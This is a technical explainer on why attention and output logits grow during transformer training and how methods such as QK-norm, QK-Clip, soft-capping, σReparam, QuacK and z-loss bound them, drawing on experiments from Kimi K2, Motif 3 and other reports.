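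| Vector lengths | Logits | Weight on the first key | $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 and 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 |
| Doubled once | 8 and 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| Doubled twice | 32 and 16 | 0.9999999 | 0.0000001 |

Longer vectors offset a little of this loss, because the query's gradient is also proportional to the lengths of the keys. But the keys have grown only fourfold, while $p(1-p)$ has shrunk by a factor of about 1.7 million, so training can hardly correct the head if it is attending to the wrong token.

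A vanishing gradient explains why a head stops learning, but not why the loss diverges. Near-ties between logits are probably more dangerous. When two logits are equal, $p(1-p)$ is at its maximum of 0.25, and long query and key vectors make the head very sensitive to parameter changes. If both logits are 2 and a small parameter change lowers one of them by 10%, the other key's attention weight rises from 0.50 to 0.55. If both logits are 32, the same 10% change raises it to 0.96. A head with very large logits may therefore barely respond to most updates and then suddenly switch from one token to another.

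### Entropy collapse

Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, studied the same problem at Apple with a different summary statistic. They measured how widely attention is spread. If $A_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ in a text of $T$ tokens, the attention entropy of token $i$ is

$$\mathrm{Ent}(A_i) = -\sum_{j=1}^{T} A_{ij}\log A_{ij}$$

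Attention entropy is zero when one token gets all the weight and $\log T$ when all $T$ tokens get equal weight. For 2,000 tokens, $\log T$ is about 7.6. In the two-key example, the entropy falls from 0.58 to 0.09 and then to about 0.000002.

The team averaged attention entropy over heads, tokens and examples during training. In a well-tuned vision transformer, sharp dips in entropy coincided with oscillations in the loss. When they doubled the learning rate, entropy fell to nearly zero and training diverged. They called this pathologically low entropy "entropy collapse" and found it in models for several tasks. In their experiments, it tended to come with large rather than vanishing gradients, which fits the idea that near-ties cause much of the damage.

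Low attention entropy could be a symptom of instability rather than a cause, so Zhai and colleagues lowered it deliberately by multiplying all of a vision transformer's attention logits by ten during training. When they did this at epoch 10, during the learning-rate warm-up, entropy dropped to near zero and training became unstable. When they did it at epoch 50, entropy fell less and the model recovered, though it ended up less accurate than a model trained without the change.

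After the early change, the largest curvature of the loss exceeded the optimizer's stability limit, the same kind of limit that matters for Adam's loss spikes. It stayed below the limit after the late change. This is good evidence that larger logits can cause instability, although a sudden tenfold increase is harsher than the gradual growth in a normal run.

Zhai and colleagues also proved how low the entropy can go. Let $s$ be the largest factor by which the combined query-key matrix $W_K W_Q^\top$ can stretch a vector, multiplied by the corresponding factor for $XX^\top$, where $X$ holds the layer's input. With $\beta = \exp\!\left(-s\sqrt{T/(T-1)}\right)$, every token satisfies

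$$\mathrm{Ent}(A_i) \ge \log\big(1 + (T-1)\beta\big) + \frac{s\sqrt{T(T-1)}\,\beta}{1 + (T-1)\beta}$$

For 2,000 tokens, this minimum is about 7.3 when $s = 5$, 0.9 when $s = 10$ and 0.00009 when $s = 20$. So a modest increase in the weights can make collapse possible, although the formula doesn't imply that it will happen.

Their fix, called σReparam, controls the weights directly. It replaces each weight matrix $W$ with

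$$\widehat{W} = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma(W)}\,W$$

where $\sigma(W)$ is the most that $W$ can stretch a vector and $\gamma$ is a learned number that starts at 1. A single parameter then sets the maximum stretch, so it changes smoothly even in wide matrices. The team trained a vision transformer with eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warm-up. Seven of the eight diverged with the standard method. With σReparam all eight converged, at an average accuracy of 81.4%, even though the team had also removed the normalization layers before each half-layer.

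### What query-key normalization removes

QK-norm acts on the queries and keys themselves. *DNT* (2025), a paper on a transformer with normalization in many places, writes out the version with learned gains. A query $q$ becomes

$$q' = \boldsymbol{\gamma}_q \odot \frac{\sqrt{d_h}\,q}{\lVert q\rVert}$$

where $\boldsymbol{\gamma}_q$ holds one gain for each entry and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Keys have their own gains $\boldsymbol{\gamma}_k$. If all the gains are 1, the attention logit is

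$$z' = \frac{\langle q', k'\rangle}{\sqrt{d_h}} = \sqrt{d_h}\,\cos\theta$$

The result doesn't depend on either vector's original length. Doubling the query weights doesn't change it, because the normalization divides by the doubled length. In the two-key example, both doublings would leave the logits and $p(1-p)$ unchanged.

Query-key normalization limits how large the attention logits can get. With 128-dimensional queries and keys, no logit can exceed $\sqrt{128} \approx 11.3$ while the gains are 1. A head can still put nearly all its weight on one key. For example, if a query has cosine similarities of 1 and 0.5 with two keys, the logits are 11.3 and 5.7, and the first key gets more than 99% of the weight.

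With QK-norm, no attention logit can exceed $\sqrt{d_h}$ times the largest product of a query gain and the matching key gain. If both gains rise from 1 to 3, the limit becomes nine times as high. QK-norm therefore stops the query and key weights from inflating the logits through their size, but the gains can still inflate them.

The normalization also changes the backward pass. Since lengthening a query has no effect on the logit, the query's gradient has no component that would lengthen or shorten it. *DNT* derives the effect on the weights and finds that QK-norm reduces how much the query and key matrices jointly amplify the attention layer's gradient. QK-norm doesn't replace the normalization step before attention, because the gradient for the value weights also depends on the size of the hidden state.

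Normalizing both the query and the key may not always be necessary. *QUEST* normalizes only the key and leaves the query's length free. A token can then sharpen or soften its own attention, but a long key can't draw extra attention from every query. In the ViT-Base experiment, the largest logits stayed highly stable with this method.

### Reproducing the failure in small models

Most researchers cannot afford to train an 8-billion-parameter model to study how it diverges, but Wortsman and colleagues found that much smaller models fail in the same way if the learning rate is high enough. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on C4, a collection of English web text, using batches of 256 sequences with 512 tokens each. They increased width, depth and number of heads together to make larger models, and trained each size at seven learning rates, with and without QK-norm.

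To compare models, they summarized each set of seven runs in one number called learning-rate sensitivity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta\in[a,b]}\Big[\min\big(\ell(\mathcal{A}(\eta)),\,\ell_0\big) - \ell^*\Big]$$

Here $\ell(\mathcal{A}(\eta))$ is the final validation loss after training at learning rate $\eta$, $\ell^*$ is the lowest loss at any rate in the range from $a$ to $b$, and $\ell_0$ is the loss before training. Learning-rate sensitivity is therefore the average increase in loss from not using the best rate. The minimum caps the loss of a diverged run at $\ell_0$. If six runs end with a loss of 3.0 and the seventh diverges, the seventh counts as about 10.4, the loss of an untrained model with this vocabulary. The sensitivity is then $(10.4 - 3.0)/7$, or about 1.06.

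A low score isn't always good, because a model that learned nothing at any learning rate would score zero. Wortsman and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the full loss curves as well. The score is meaningless if a change to the model or optimizer alters what the learning rate does.

Without QK-norm, larger models diverged at lower learning rates, which explains why the same settings can work at small scale and fail at large scale. With QK-norm, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3, a thousand times the lowest rate in the study.

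The curves with and without QK-norm were indistinguishable below the learning rate at which the unnormalized models failed, so in these experiments QK-norm mainly widened the range of usable learning rates.

Even with query-key normalization, learning-rate sensitivity still rose with model size, and it rose faster with depth than with width. The larger models also needed a long warm-up to stay stable at a learning rate of 0.3.

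Wortsman and colleagues tested whether simpler changes would make QK-norm unnecessary. One was μParam, which adjusts each layer's learning rate so that the best setting stays the same as a model gets wider. It did so, but models without QK-norm still failed at high learning rates. Dividing the dot product by $d_h$ instead of $\sqrt{d_h}$ didn't prevent these failures either.

### Forecasting a divergence

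The largest attention logit was useful for predicting divergence. Wortsman and colleagues recorded it in the first layer, which usually had the largest values, at step 2,000. Earlier values were uninformative, and much later the unstable runs had already diverged. Every run in which the logit at step 2,000 exceeded about 10,000 went on to diverge.

"Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities" plotted the largest attention logit against the number of parameters for each learning rate and fitted a quadratic curve. At a learning rate of 0.01, none of the models had crossed 10,000, but the curve predicted that the next size up would. When that model, which had 4.8 billion parameters, was trained without QK-norm, it diverged as predicted, and its largest logit was close to the value on the curve.

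The prediction is impressive because the team made it before running the experiment and used only one number from each smaller model. But it was a single forecast, at a learning rate far above normal for a model of that size. The threshold of 10,000 also came from observation, so it might differ for another architecture or number format.

The runs that crossed the threshold were larger or used higher learning rates, and either difference could have caused the failure. Wortsman and colleagues therefore took a network with 10 million parameters and rescaled its queries and keys before computing attention, so that the largest logit was approximately a chosen value $\kappa$. The loss began to worsen at around $\kappa = 1{,}000$. At $\kappa = 10{,}000$, it was worse than that of a model with no attention or feed-forward layers, which predicts each token from the previous one alone.

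The result supports the temperature experiment by Zhai and colleagues. Both teams deliberately changed the size of the logits, and learning suffered, so very large logits are harmful in themselves. Neither experiment required knowing what any head was attending to.

### Why the logits grow

Wortsman and colleagues found that the logits grew because the norms of the queries and keys increased, while the cosine similarity between them did not. They suggest that this happens because weights tend to grow during training and attention logits are unusually sensitive to the size of the weights.

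An ordinary layer multiplies a normalized input by one weight matrix, so tripling the weights triples its output. An attention logit is the dot product of two such outputs, a query and a key, so tripling both sets of weights makes the logit nine times as large. This would explain why attention logits were the first values to become a problem in the models studied.

Softmax saturation doesn't seem to start the growth. Wortsman and colleagues replaced the softmax with a function that acts on each logit separately, and the logits still grew out of control. The $p(1-p)$ term, which shrinks as the softmax saturates, can still explain some of the damage that large logits do.

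Hajra (2025), in *Dense Local Dependencies Induce Attention-Logit Explosion and Training Instability*, proposes a different cause of logit growth. In text, the next token often depends on many of the tokens just before it. To capture this fully, an attention head would need a matrix of attention weights with a band along its diagonal, where each token attends to its own recent neighbours.

Such a pattern is hard for a head to produce in a long text. For $n$ tokens, the band pattern has rank about $n$, meaning that nearly all its rows are linearly independent. But the head computes its logits from queries and keys with only $d_h$ entries each, so the logit matrix has rank at most $d_h$. Hajra argues that when $n$ is much larger than $d_h$, the head can approximate the pattern only by making the logits very large.

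He tested this by training a single attention operation to reproduce random band patterns, in which each token attended to about half of the 50 tokens before it. With 25 entries per query, the logits needed to reach a fixed accuracy grew rapidly as the sequence length rose from 100 to 2,500. Doubling the entries to 50 substantially reduced the required logits. An operation that could see only the last 50 tokens needed much smaller logits, which barely changed between lengths of 500 and 2,500.

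The pattern was similar in a small GPT-2 model trained on books, with 64 entries per query. Training in BF16 was stable with sequences of 512 tokens but diverged with 2,000 and 8,000. At a length of 2,000, the logits kept growing when queries had 64 or 128 entries, but levelled off and later fell with 256 or 384. Replacing some heads with ones that attended only to nearby tokens also slowed logit growth in the remaining heads.

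Hajra's evidence is persuasive for long sequences, but his explanation can't be complete. The vision model by Dehghani and colleagues used only 256 tokens per image. Wortsman and colleagues saw logits explode with 512 tokens. Hajra's own language model was stable at that length, though he trained it at a much lower learning rate. Hajra also discusses a theoretical objection based on earlier work, which proved that even a small number of entries can approximate any sufficiently sparse attention pattern. He responds that the proof allows a small error for every token, and that these errors can add up over a long text.

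The two explanations are compatible. Local patterns may lead training to increase the logits, and larger query and key weights are one way to increase them. The loss can keep falling for a long time while the logits grow.

Rounding error contributes to the failure of runs with large logits. Hajra found that training was substantially more stable in FP32 than in BF16. Near 10,000, neighbouring BF16 values are 64 apart, so storing logits of that size in BF16 can erase smaller differences between tokens' logits. Wortsman and colleagues also trained in BF16, so their threshold may partly reflect the number format.

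### Gains that keep growing

QK-norm with learned gains can leave a second way for the logits to grow. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a family of models that fill in missing table entries. The models read the complete rows as examples and use attention to find the relevant ones. In longer tables, attention tends to spread over too many rows, so the models multiply the logits by a learned scale that depends on the table's length.

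These scales grew too much in longer runs and larger models. Without QK-norm, their growth preceded abrupt jumps in the gradient norm and training loss. The team then added QK-norm with learned gains and an extra learned scale for each query entry, but the gains and extra scale kept growing in the first layer of the part of the network that compares rows. Because these factors multiply, a fivefold rise in each of the query gains, key gains and extra scale would make the logits 125 times as large.

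The training loss barely changed while this happened, and the gradient norm rose only later, so monitoring the loss alone would not have revealed the problem. QK-norm had masked the early symptoms without removing every cause, and the team had to monitor the gains to find the remaining causes.

Removing the gains and the extra scale left one learned coefficient per head to set the sharpness of its attention. This coefficient was also subject to weight decay. The new design was stable enough to train in 16-bit formats instead of FP32, which cut the time for test runs of 100,000 steps from 6.95 hours to 5.08.

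Even this version was sensitive to rounding. In the first training stage for models that predict numbers, BF16 caused the average coefficient in one layer to grow to about 30 times its value under FP16, a 16-bit format with finer precision but a narrower range. Predictions got worse, so the team used FP16 for that stage.

Qu and colleagues suspect that a feedback loop sharpens attention. A head that concentrates its attention on a few rows produces a larger output than one that spreads it over many, because the value vectors cancel less. If the larger output reduces the loss, training will sharpen attention further. To test this, they normalized the attention output before adding it to the hidden state. This stabilized training but reduced accuracy in short runs, so they dropped it. The result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since limiting the output could also help for other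 reasons.

### Normalizing heads together or separately

The effect of QK-norm also depends on which values it normalizes together. Per-head QK-norm fixes the length of each head's query. Layer-wise QK-norm joins the queries from all the heads in a layer into one vector and fixes only the length of that vector. Wortsman and colleagues found that the per-head version performed slightly better under AdamW.

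The difference was more serious under Muon. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes an 8.9-billion-parameter language model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory that inherited layer-wise QK-norm from OLMo-3-7B, an earlier open model. Its attention logits kept growing despite the normalization. A few heads had much larger query and key weights than the others, and spikes in the gradient norm followed.

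The model has 32 heads with 128 entries each, so the joined query has 4,096 entries and a length of 64 after normalization with gains of 1. If the heads share the length of the joined query and key equally, each head's query and key have a length of about 11.3, and no logit can exceed 11.3. But if one head took almost the entire length of both, its logits could approach $64 \times 64/\sqrt{128}$, or about 362. This layer-wise limit is 32 times as high because the normalization constrains the heads only as a group.

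To find the cause, the team ran matched tests with AdamW and Muon and compared layer-wise and per-head QK-norm under Muon. Logits grew in the ordinary OLMo-style model under Muon, so the new architecture wasn't responsible. Switching to per-head QK-norm, with all other settings the same, kept the logits bounded. The team's explanation is that Muon updates the query matrix for all heads as a unit, which couples their updates, and layer-wise normalization does not stop a few heads from dominating.

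The per-head test is strong evidence for the fix, but the explanation is less certain because the team didn't test a version of Muon that updates each head separately. Other ways of limiting the logits include QK-Clip, which shrinks the weights of individual heads, and soft-capping, which compresses the logits.

The team nevertheless kept layer-wise QK-norm for its main run, to compare the model fairly with OLMo-3-7B. The model still completed its first stage of 5.73 trillion tokens with a lower loss than OLMo-3-7B. Growing attention logits are a warning sign, but they don't always ruin a run.

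## Clipping and other ways to bound attention logits

QK-norm limits attention logits by rescaling every query and key, but this is inefficient in some attention designs. Moonshot AI faced this problem with Kimi K2, an MoE model with about one trillion parameters, and developed QK-Clip. This method leaves the attention computation unchanged and shrinks a head's query and key weights when that head's largest logit passes a threshold. In *Kimi K2*, Bai, Bao and colleagues (2025) combine QK-Clip with the Muon optimizer and call the result MuonClip. They report training the model on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike.

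### Why Kimi K2 needed a different fix

When a language model generates text, it normally stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This takes a lot of memory in a long text. Kimi K2 uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), which stores a short vector $c_j$ for each token $j$ instead. Each head has a matrix $W$ that could turn this vector into a full key $Wc_j$, but the model can compute the dot product with a query $q_i$ without building the key:

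$$q_i^\top (W c_j) = (W^\top q_i)^\top c_j$$

The model multiplies the query by $W^\top$ once and takes the dot product of the result with each stored vector, so it doesn't have to build the full keys. QK-norm requires the length of every key, so the model would have to build them.

QK-norm still works while an MLA model trains, and the difficulty arises at inference. In *Controlling changes to attention logits*, Anson and Aitchison (2025) trained MLA models with about a billion parameters and found that QK-norm kept the largest logit under control.

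Kimi K2 needed some way to limit its attention logits. When the team trained a 53-billion-parameter MoE model with plain Muon, the largest logit quickly passed 1,000. In the team's experience, logits this large are more common with Muon than with AdamW, and they usually lead to loss spikes and sometimes to divergence.

To explain the difference, the team hypothesizes that a Muon update may be more likely to line up with directions that the weight matrix already stretches, and to stretch them further. This is because a Muon update is about the same size in every direction, whereas a few directions usually dominate an Adam update. In an earlier 16-billion-parameter model, the weights did spread over more directions under Muon than under Adam, which fits the hypothesis but doesn't show that the spread causes the logits to grow.

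### The clipping rule

QK-Clip starts from the largest attention logit that each head $h$ produces anywhere in the batch:

$$S^h_{\max} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\,\max_{i,j}\,\langle q_i^h, k_j^h\rangle$$

The training program records this number during the forward pass, and Muon then updates the weights as usual. After the update, the program computes a factor for each head from the threshold $\tau$, which was 100 for Kimi K2:

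$$\gamma_h = \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{S^h_{\max}}\right)$$

In ordinary attention, the program multiplies both the head's query weights and its key weights by $\sqrt{\gamma_h}$. If a head's largest logit is 400, then $\gamma_h = 100/400 = 0.25$ and $\sqrt{\gamma_h} = 0.5$, so both matrices shrink by half. The same inputs then give a logit of 100. A head whose largest logit is 80 has $\gamma_h = 1$, so its weights do not change.

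The rule doesn't alter the forward or backward pass in which the logit is measured, so a new batch can push a head's logits above 100 for a step before the next clip brings them back down.

MLA needs a small variation. Each query and key has a content part and a rotary part, which encodes the token's position. All heads share the same rotary key, so shrinking it for one head would affect all the others. The program therefore leaves the rotary key unchanged and multiplies the head's rotary query weights by the full $\gamma_h$. If the logit of 400 consists of 300 from the content part and 100 from the rotary part, halving the content query and key reduces 300 to 75, and quartering the rotary query reduces 100 to 25, so the total is again 100.

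The team also considered using one factor for all heads. But only a few heads had exploding logits, and a factor of 0.25 would also have cut a healthy head's largest logit from 20 to 5.

In the full run, the largest logit soon reached 100 and stayed there until about 30% of the way through training, when it began to settle at lower values. During the first 70,000 steps, about 500 of Kimi K2's 3,904 heads (12.7%) triggered the rule at least once. After that, every head stayed below the threshold, so the rule had no further effect.

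*Kimi K2* plots the loss at every step without smoothing, leaving out only the very beginning, and the curve has no visible spikes, which is impressive for a model of this size. By contrast, the largest K2-Horizon model needed frequent rollbacks. But the two runs differed in many ways, and the Kimi team didn't train a second trillion-parameter model without clipping. The run therefore shows that QK-Clip is compatible with very stable training, and the earlier test with plain Muon suggests that it helped.

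The evidence that clipping does little harm is better. The team trained two 3-billion-parameter MoE models, one with plain Muon and one with MuonClip at a strict threshold of 30. The loss curves were nearly the same, and the clipped model was not significantly worse on downstream tasks.

### Getting the maximum cheaply

QK-Clip needs the largest logit, but modern attention programs never store the full set of logits. For a text of 262,144 tokens, a head that attends to every earlier token computes about 34 billion of them. FlashAttention, a widely used program for computing attention on GPUs, processes the logits in blocks and discards each block after using it.

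FlashAttention already tracks the maximum logit for each query to avoid overflow. Raising $e$ to a large logit could exceed the range of the number format, so the program first subtracts the query's largest logit from all of its logits, which leaves the softmax unchanged. Since the program processes one block at a time, it keeps a running maximum and rescales its earlier sum whenever the maximum rises.

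Suppose a query has logits of 3 and 8 in the first block and 5 and 12 in the second. After the first block, the maximum is 8 and the sum is $e^{-5} + 1 \approx 1.007$. The second block raises the maximum to 12, so the program multiplies the old sum by $e^{-4}$ and adds $e^{-7} + 1$, which gives about 1.019. The program ends with both the correct softmax denominator and the largest logit for that query.

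*Motif 3* modified FlashAttention-4 to combine the running maxima into one number per head, which added negligible work. The training program then took the largest value across the GPUs that processed different parts of the batch and passed it to the optimizer. Recomputing all the logits to find the maximum would have required another pass over every pair of tokens in every layer.

The Motif team checked and clipped the logits only every ten steps, using a threshold of 100 for the main part of training and 200 for the stage with texts of up to 256,000 tokens.

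### When several heads share a key

The first version of the rule failed in Motif 3's preliminary experiments because groups of query heads share the same keys. Clipping repeatedly shrank the shared key weights faster than training could restore them, and the weights fell toward zero.

A shared key is more likely to be clipped because any of its query heads can trigger a clip. Motif 3 has 80 query heads and 16 key heads, so five query heads share each key. The team argues that a shared key also recovers more slowly, because the gradients from its query heads point in different directions and partly cancel. It estimates that with $G$ query heads per key, this cancellation weakens the recovery signal by a factor of about $\sqrt{G}$.

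The team therefore gave the key a smaller share of the shrinking. It multiplied the content part of the key weights by $\gamma_h^{\,r}$ and that of the query weights by $\gamma_h^{\,1-r}$, with

$$r = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{G}}$$

For $G = 5$, $r$ is about 0.31. If the largest logit is 400, clipping multiplies the key weights by 0.65 instead of 0.5, and the query weights by 0.38. The product is still 0.25, so the logit falls to 100 as before. If several query heads in a group need clipping, the program uses the smallest $\gamma_h$ among them for the shared key.

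This failure shows that clipping could keep the largest logit near its target while the key weights shrank toward zero. The engineers had to check the size of the weights as well as the largest logit to see that the rule was damaging the model.

### Acting on the logit, the weights or the update

Soft-capping is the most direct alternative, since it changes the logit itself. A common form replaces each logit $z$ with

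$$z' = c\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{z}{c}\right)$$

which is close to $z$ when $z$ is small and can never exceed the cap $c$. With a cap of 100, a logit of 20 becomes 19.7, a logit of 200 becomes 96.4 and a logit of 400 becomes 99.9. So the cap hardly affects small logits but reduces the difference between the two large ones from 200 to 3.5. QK-Clip would turn 400 and 200 into 100 and 50, which preserves their ratio.

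The Kimi team rejected soft-capping because the underlying dot products can keep growing even when the logits are capped. At a logit of 400 before capping, the cap multiplies the gradient by about 0.001, so training has almost no signal to reduce the dot product. Any rounding error in very large queries and keys also enters the logit before it is capped.

Spectral reparametrization (σReparam), from Apple's work on entropy collapse, controls how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector. It therefore covers the worst case over all possible inputs, even if no real text comes close to it. QK-Clip also changes weights, but only after a real batch has produced a large logit.

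Anson and Aitchison limit how far each update can move the logits. If $\Delta q$ and $\Delta k$ are the changes to a query and a key in one training step, the logit changes by approximately

$$\Delta z \approx \frac{\langle \Delta q, k\rangle + \langle q, \Delta k\rangle}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The same small change to the query therefore moves the logit ten times as far if the key is ten times as long. Their method, QuacK, compensates by making the learning rate for a head's query weights inversely proportional to the size of its key weights, and vice versa. For the query weights, the rate is

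$$\eta_Q = \rho\,\eta\,\frac{\lVert W_K^{(0)}\rVert}{\lVert W_K\rVert}$$

where $\eta$ is the base learning rate, $W_K^{(0)}$ holds the initial key weights and $\rho$ is a constant that engineers have to tune. If the key weights triple in size, the query weights learn at a third of their original rate. Anson and Aitchison prove that this limits the change in any logit per step, however large the weights become, provided that the inputs have a fixed length and the weights don't shrink toward zero. The logits can still become large over many steps.

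| Method | What it changes | When it acts | How large values can still arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK-norm | Queries and keys | Every forward pass | Learned gains can grow |
| Soft-capping | Attention logits | Every forward pass | Dot products can grow before the cap |
| σReparam | Weight matrices | Every forward pass | The learned scale can grow |
| QK-Clip | Query and key weights of a head | After an update, if the head passed the threshold | Logits can exceed the threshold until the next clip |
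| QuacK | Learning rates of query and key weights | Every update | Logits can grow gradually |

### How the methods compare in training

Anson and Aitchison compared QK-norm, QK-Clip and QuacK on models with about one billion parameters, using both ordinary attention and MLA. They trained each model with Muon for 5,000 steps, or about one billion tokens, at base learning rates of 0.0003, 0.003 and 0.03. They tried QK-Clip with thresholds of 30 and 100.

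At a learning rate of 0.0003, all the methods performed similarly, with QK-norm slightly ahead. Higher learning rates gave much better results but also larger differences between the methods. With MLA at 0.003, a model without any intervention never got below a loss of 4.5 in 1,500 steps, so the researchers stopped the run. QK-Clip did worse than QuacK at this rate, especially with MLA. At 0.03, QK-Clip was unstable, and its loss with MLA was so far above 2 that the researchers left it off the plot.

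QuacK was stable at all three rates. With ordinary attention, it was slightly worse than QK-norm but trained about 10% faster because it skips the normalization. With MLA, it was the best of the methods that remain efficient at inference. Lowering the learning rates of the query and key weights by a fixed factor was also stable, but less accurate.

These results don't contradict Kimi K2's smooth training run. QK-Clip corrects the weights only after an update, so it probably works well when logits grow over many steps and less well when a single step can do serious damage. The comparison covers only one architecture, one dataset and short runs, whereas Kimi K2 trained on more than 15,000 times as many tokens. QuacK looks promising for high learning rates, but it needs testing at a much larger scale.

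### Are large logits always a fault?

In *Muon-RT*, Das, Verma and Mishra (2026) report very large logits in a working model, although all of these methods assume that such logits are a problem. They measured the largest logit of every head in Alibaba's open language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 24 prompts. The highest was about 4,800, and between 26 and 28 heads exceeded 100, the threshold used for Kimi K2. Das and colleagues identify these as attention-sink heads, which get their large logits from constants that the model adds to its queries and keys.

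Clipping such a model at 100 would change it considerably. For the head with a maximum of 4,800, $\gamma_h$ would be about 0.02, and every difference between its logits would shrink by a factor of 48. In a choice between two tokens whose logits originally differed by 48, the higher one's share of the weight would fall from practically all to 73%. The program would also have to shrink the added constants, since shrinking the weight matrices alone would leave much of the large logits in place.

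The large logits also remained stable when Das and colleagues fine-tuned the model on science questions and tool use with AdamW, Muon and their own variant, Muon-RT. The model's largest logit stayed within 1% of its original value under all three optimizers. The largest heads grew by at most 13% to 20%, and the size of the query and key weights changed by less than 0.05%. But these runs had no more than 252 steps and used low learning rates, so they provide little evidence about whether logits of this size would be safe during a full training run.

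Das and colleagues tested QK-Clip with a separate threshold for each head, set 10% above the largest logit that head produced in the first ten steps, instead of a threshold of 100. Clipping raised accuracy on tool use from 69.1% to 73.2% with a version of Muon that keeps no running average of the gradient, but reduced it from 71.1% to 66.0% with Muon-RT at a fixed learning rate.

Improved stability doesn't easily explain the gain, because the logits weren't growing. The gain may be partly noise. In the same set of experiments, raising one of Muon-RT's settings from 0.05 to 0.1 increased accuracy from 67.0% to 74.2%, but raising it again to 0.2 lowered accuracy to 68.0%, so differences of a few points warrant caution.

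The loss under Muon-RT has a clearer explanation. This optimizer compares the model's weights with a slowly updated average of them and uses the difference as a record of recent learning. A clip changes the weights but not the average. In a test on one query matrix, shrinking a single head by 10% created a difference of 1.9% of the matrix's size, compared with 0.1% to 0.3% from learning. Muon-RT then moves the weights further in the direction of this difference, so it keeps shrinking the head, and the effect takes about 225 steps to fade. Clipping the average as well raised accuracy only to 67.3%, so this may not be the only problem.

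A threshold chosen by observation is specific to the setup it was chosen for. In experiments by Wortsman and colleagues, training became unstable when attention logits exceeded about 10,000. Kimi K2 used a clipping threshold of 100, and the Motif team used 200 for long texts. Qwen2.5 works with logits as large as 4,800, probably because only a few specialized heads produce them.

The exact threshold may matter less when logits are growing out of control. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) tested this in low-precision training with a program that switches on per-head QK-norm at a set threshold. In one test, thresholds of 30, 100 and 1,000 all triggered the fix before step 8,500, the point at which the same run collapsed without it. The final losses were 3.21, 3.19 and 3.19, although the run with the lowest threshold was 1,600 steps shorter. QK-Clip worked in place of QK-norm in two further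 runs at a threshold of 100.

Clipping logits from the start of training also differs from clipping them in a finished model. The small MoE model trained with a threshold of 30 could learn attention patterns that didn't need larger logits, whereas Qwen2.5's sink heads already depend on large logits. For a model someone else trained, a sudden rise above a head's usual logit level is probably a better warning sign than any fixed threshold.

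## Output logits, z-loss and the later explanation by rounding error

QK-norm and QK-Clip act only on attention, so a model with them can still fail at its last layer, the LM head. The output logits sometimes drift far from zero late in training, and slow divergence often follows. The usual fix is z-loss, a small penalty on this drift. Engineers used z-loss for years without a tested explanation for why the drift does harm. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that much of the harm comes from rounding error.

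### The penalty and its gradient

Taking logarithms of the softmax formula $p_i = e^{y_i}/Z$, where $Z = \sum_j e^{y_j}$, gives $\log p_i = y_i - \log Z$. So when $\log Z$ is zero, each output logit equals the log-probability of its token. z-loss penalizes the distance from this point:

$$\mathcal{L}_z = \lambda\,(\log Z)^2$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ is usually 0.0001. Raising $y_i$ slightly raises $\log Z$ at the rate $e^{y_i}/Z$, which is $p_i$, so the chain rule gives

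$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_z}{\partial y_i} = 2\lambda\,\log Z\;p_i$$

This gradient lowers the logits when $\log Z$ is positive and raises them when $\log Z$ is negative, with the largest changes to the logits of the most probable tokens.

Suppose the logits for a vocabulary of three tokens are 2, 1 and 0. Then $\log Z$ is about 2.41 and the penalty is about 0.0006. Adding 256 to every logit raises $\log Z$ to about 258.41 and the penalty to about 6.7, but the probabilities remain 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

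Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the ordinary loss. The gradient of that loss for logit $i$ is $p_i - t_i$, where $t_i$ is 1 for the actual next token and 0 for all others. The probabilities and the targets each add up to one, so these gradients add up to zero and have no component that moves all the logits up or down together. The z-loss gradients add up to $2\lambda\log Z$, so z-loss can move the logits together. Kim (2026) draws attention to this difference in *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers*.

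Kim also warns against judging z-loss by the size of the penalty alone. The length of its gradient is $2\lambda\,|\log Z|$ times the length of the probability vector. That vector has length 1 if one token has all the probability, but about 1/179 if 32,101 tokens share it equally. Two predictions with the same penalty can therefore have gradients that differ in size by a factor of up to 179, and a falling z-loss curve can hide a few unusually large updates.

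### From Mesh TensorFlow to mixture-of-experts routers

*ST-MoE* (Zoph, Bello and colleagues, 2022) traces z-loss to the code of Mesh TensorFlow, a Google library for training models across many processors, though later papers often credit PaLM with introducing it. PaLM's engineers used z-loss with a coefficient of 0.0001, and the developers of many later models copied that value. PaLM still had loss spikes, so z-loss doesn't remove every cause of instability.

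Zoph and colleagues adapted the penalty to MoE models. Their router computes one logit per expert and applies a softmax to them. For $B$ tokens and $N$ experts, with $x_{bj}$ as the logit of expert $j$ for token $b$, the router z-loss is

$$L_{\text{router}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\Big(\log\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{x_{bj}}\Big)^2$$

They chose a coefficient of 0.001 because it gave the best model quality.

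To compare this penalty with other fixes, they needed a model that took little compute to train but was often unstable. They chose one with 32 experts per MoE layer and trained it for 20,000 steps on multilingual text, which made instability more likely. They measured quality as negative log perplexity, so values closer to zero are better.

| Change | Stable runs | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 6 | −1.755 |
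| Router z-loss | 3 of 3 | −1.741 |
| Random noise in the router | 3 of 3 | −1.777 |
| Dropout (randomly zeroing activations) | 3 of 3 | −1.822 |
| Feed-forward layers without a gate | 3 of 3 | −1.849 |
| RMSNorm without learned gains | 3 of 3 | −2.020 |
| Tighter limit on each update | 3 of 3 | −4.206 |

The stability results are weak evidence on their own. If two thirds of unmodified runs are stable, three out of three will be stable by chance about 30% of the time. The quality column is more useful, because every other change made the model worse. The small gain from router z-loss is within the variation between runs, so it suggests only that router z-loss does not reduce quality. Zoph and colleagues then used router z-loss to train a model with 269 billion parameters.

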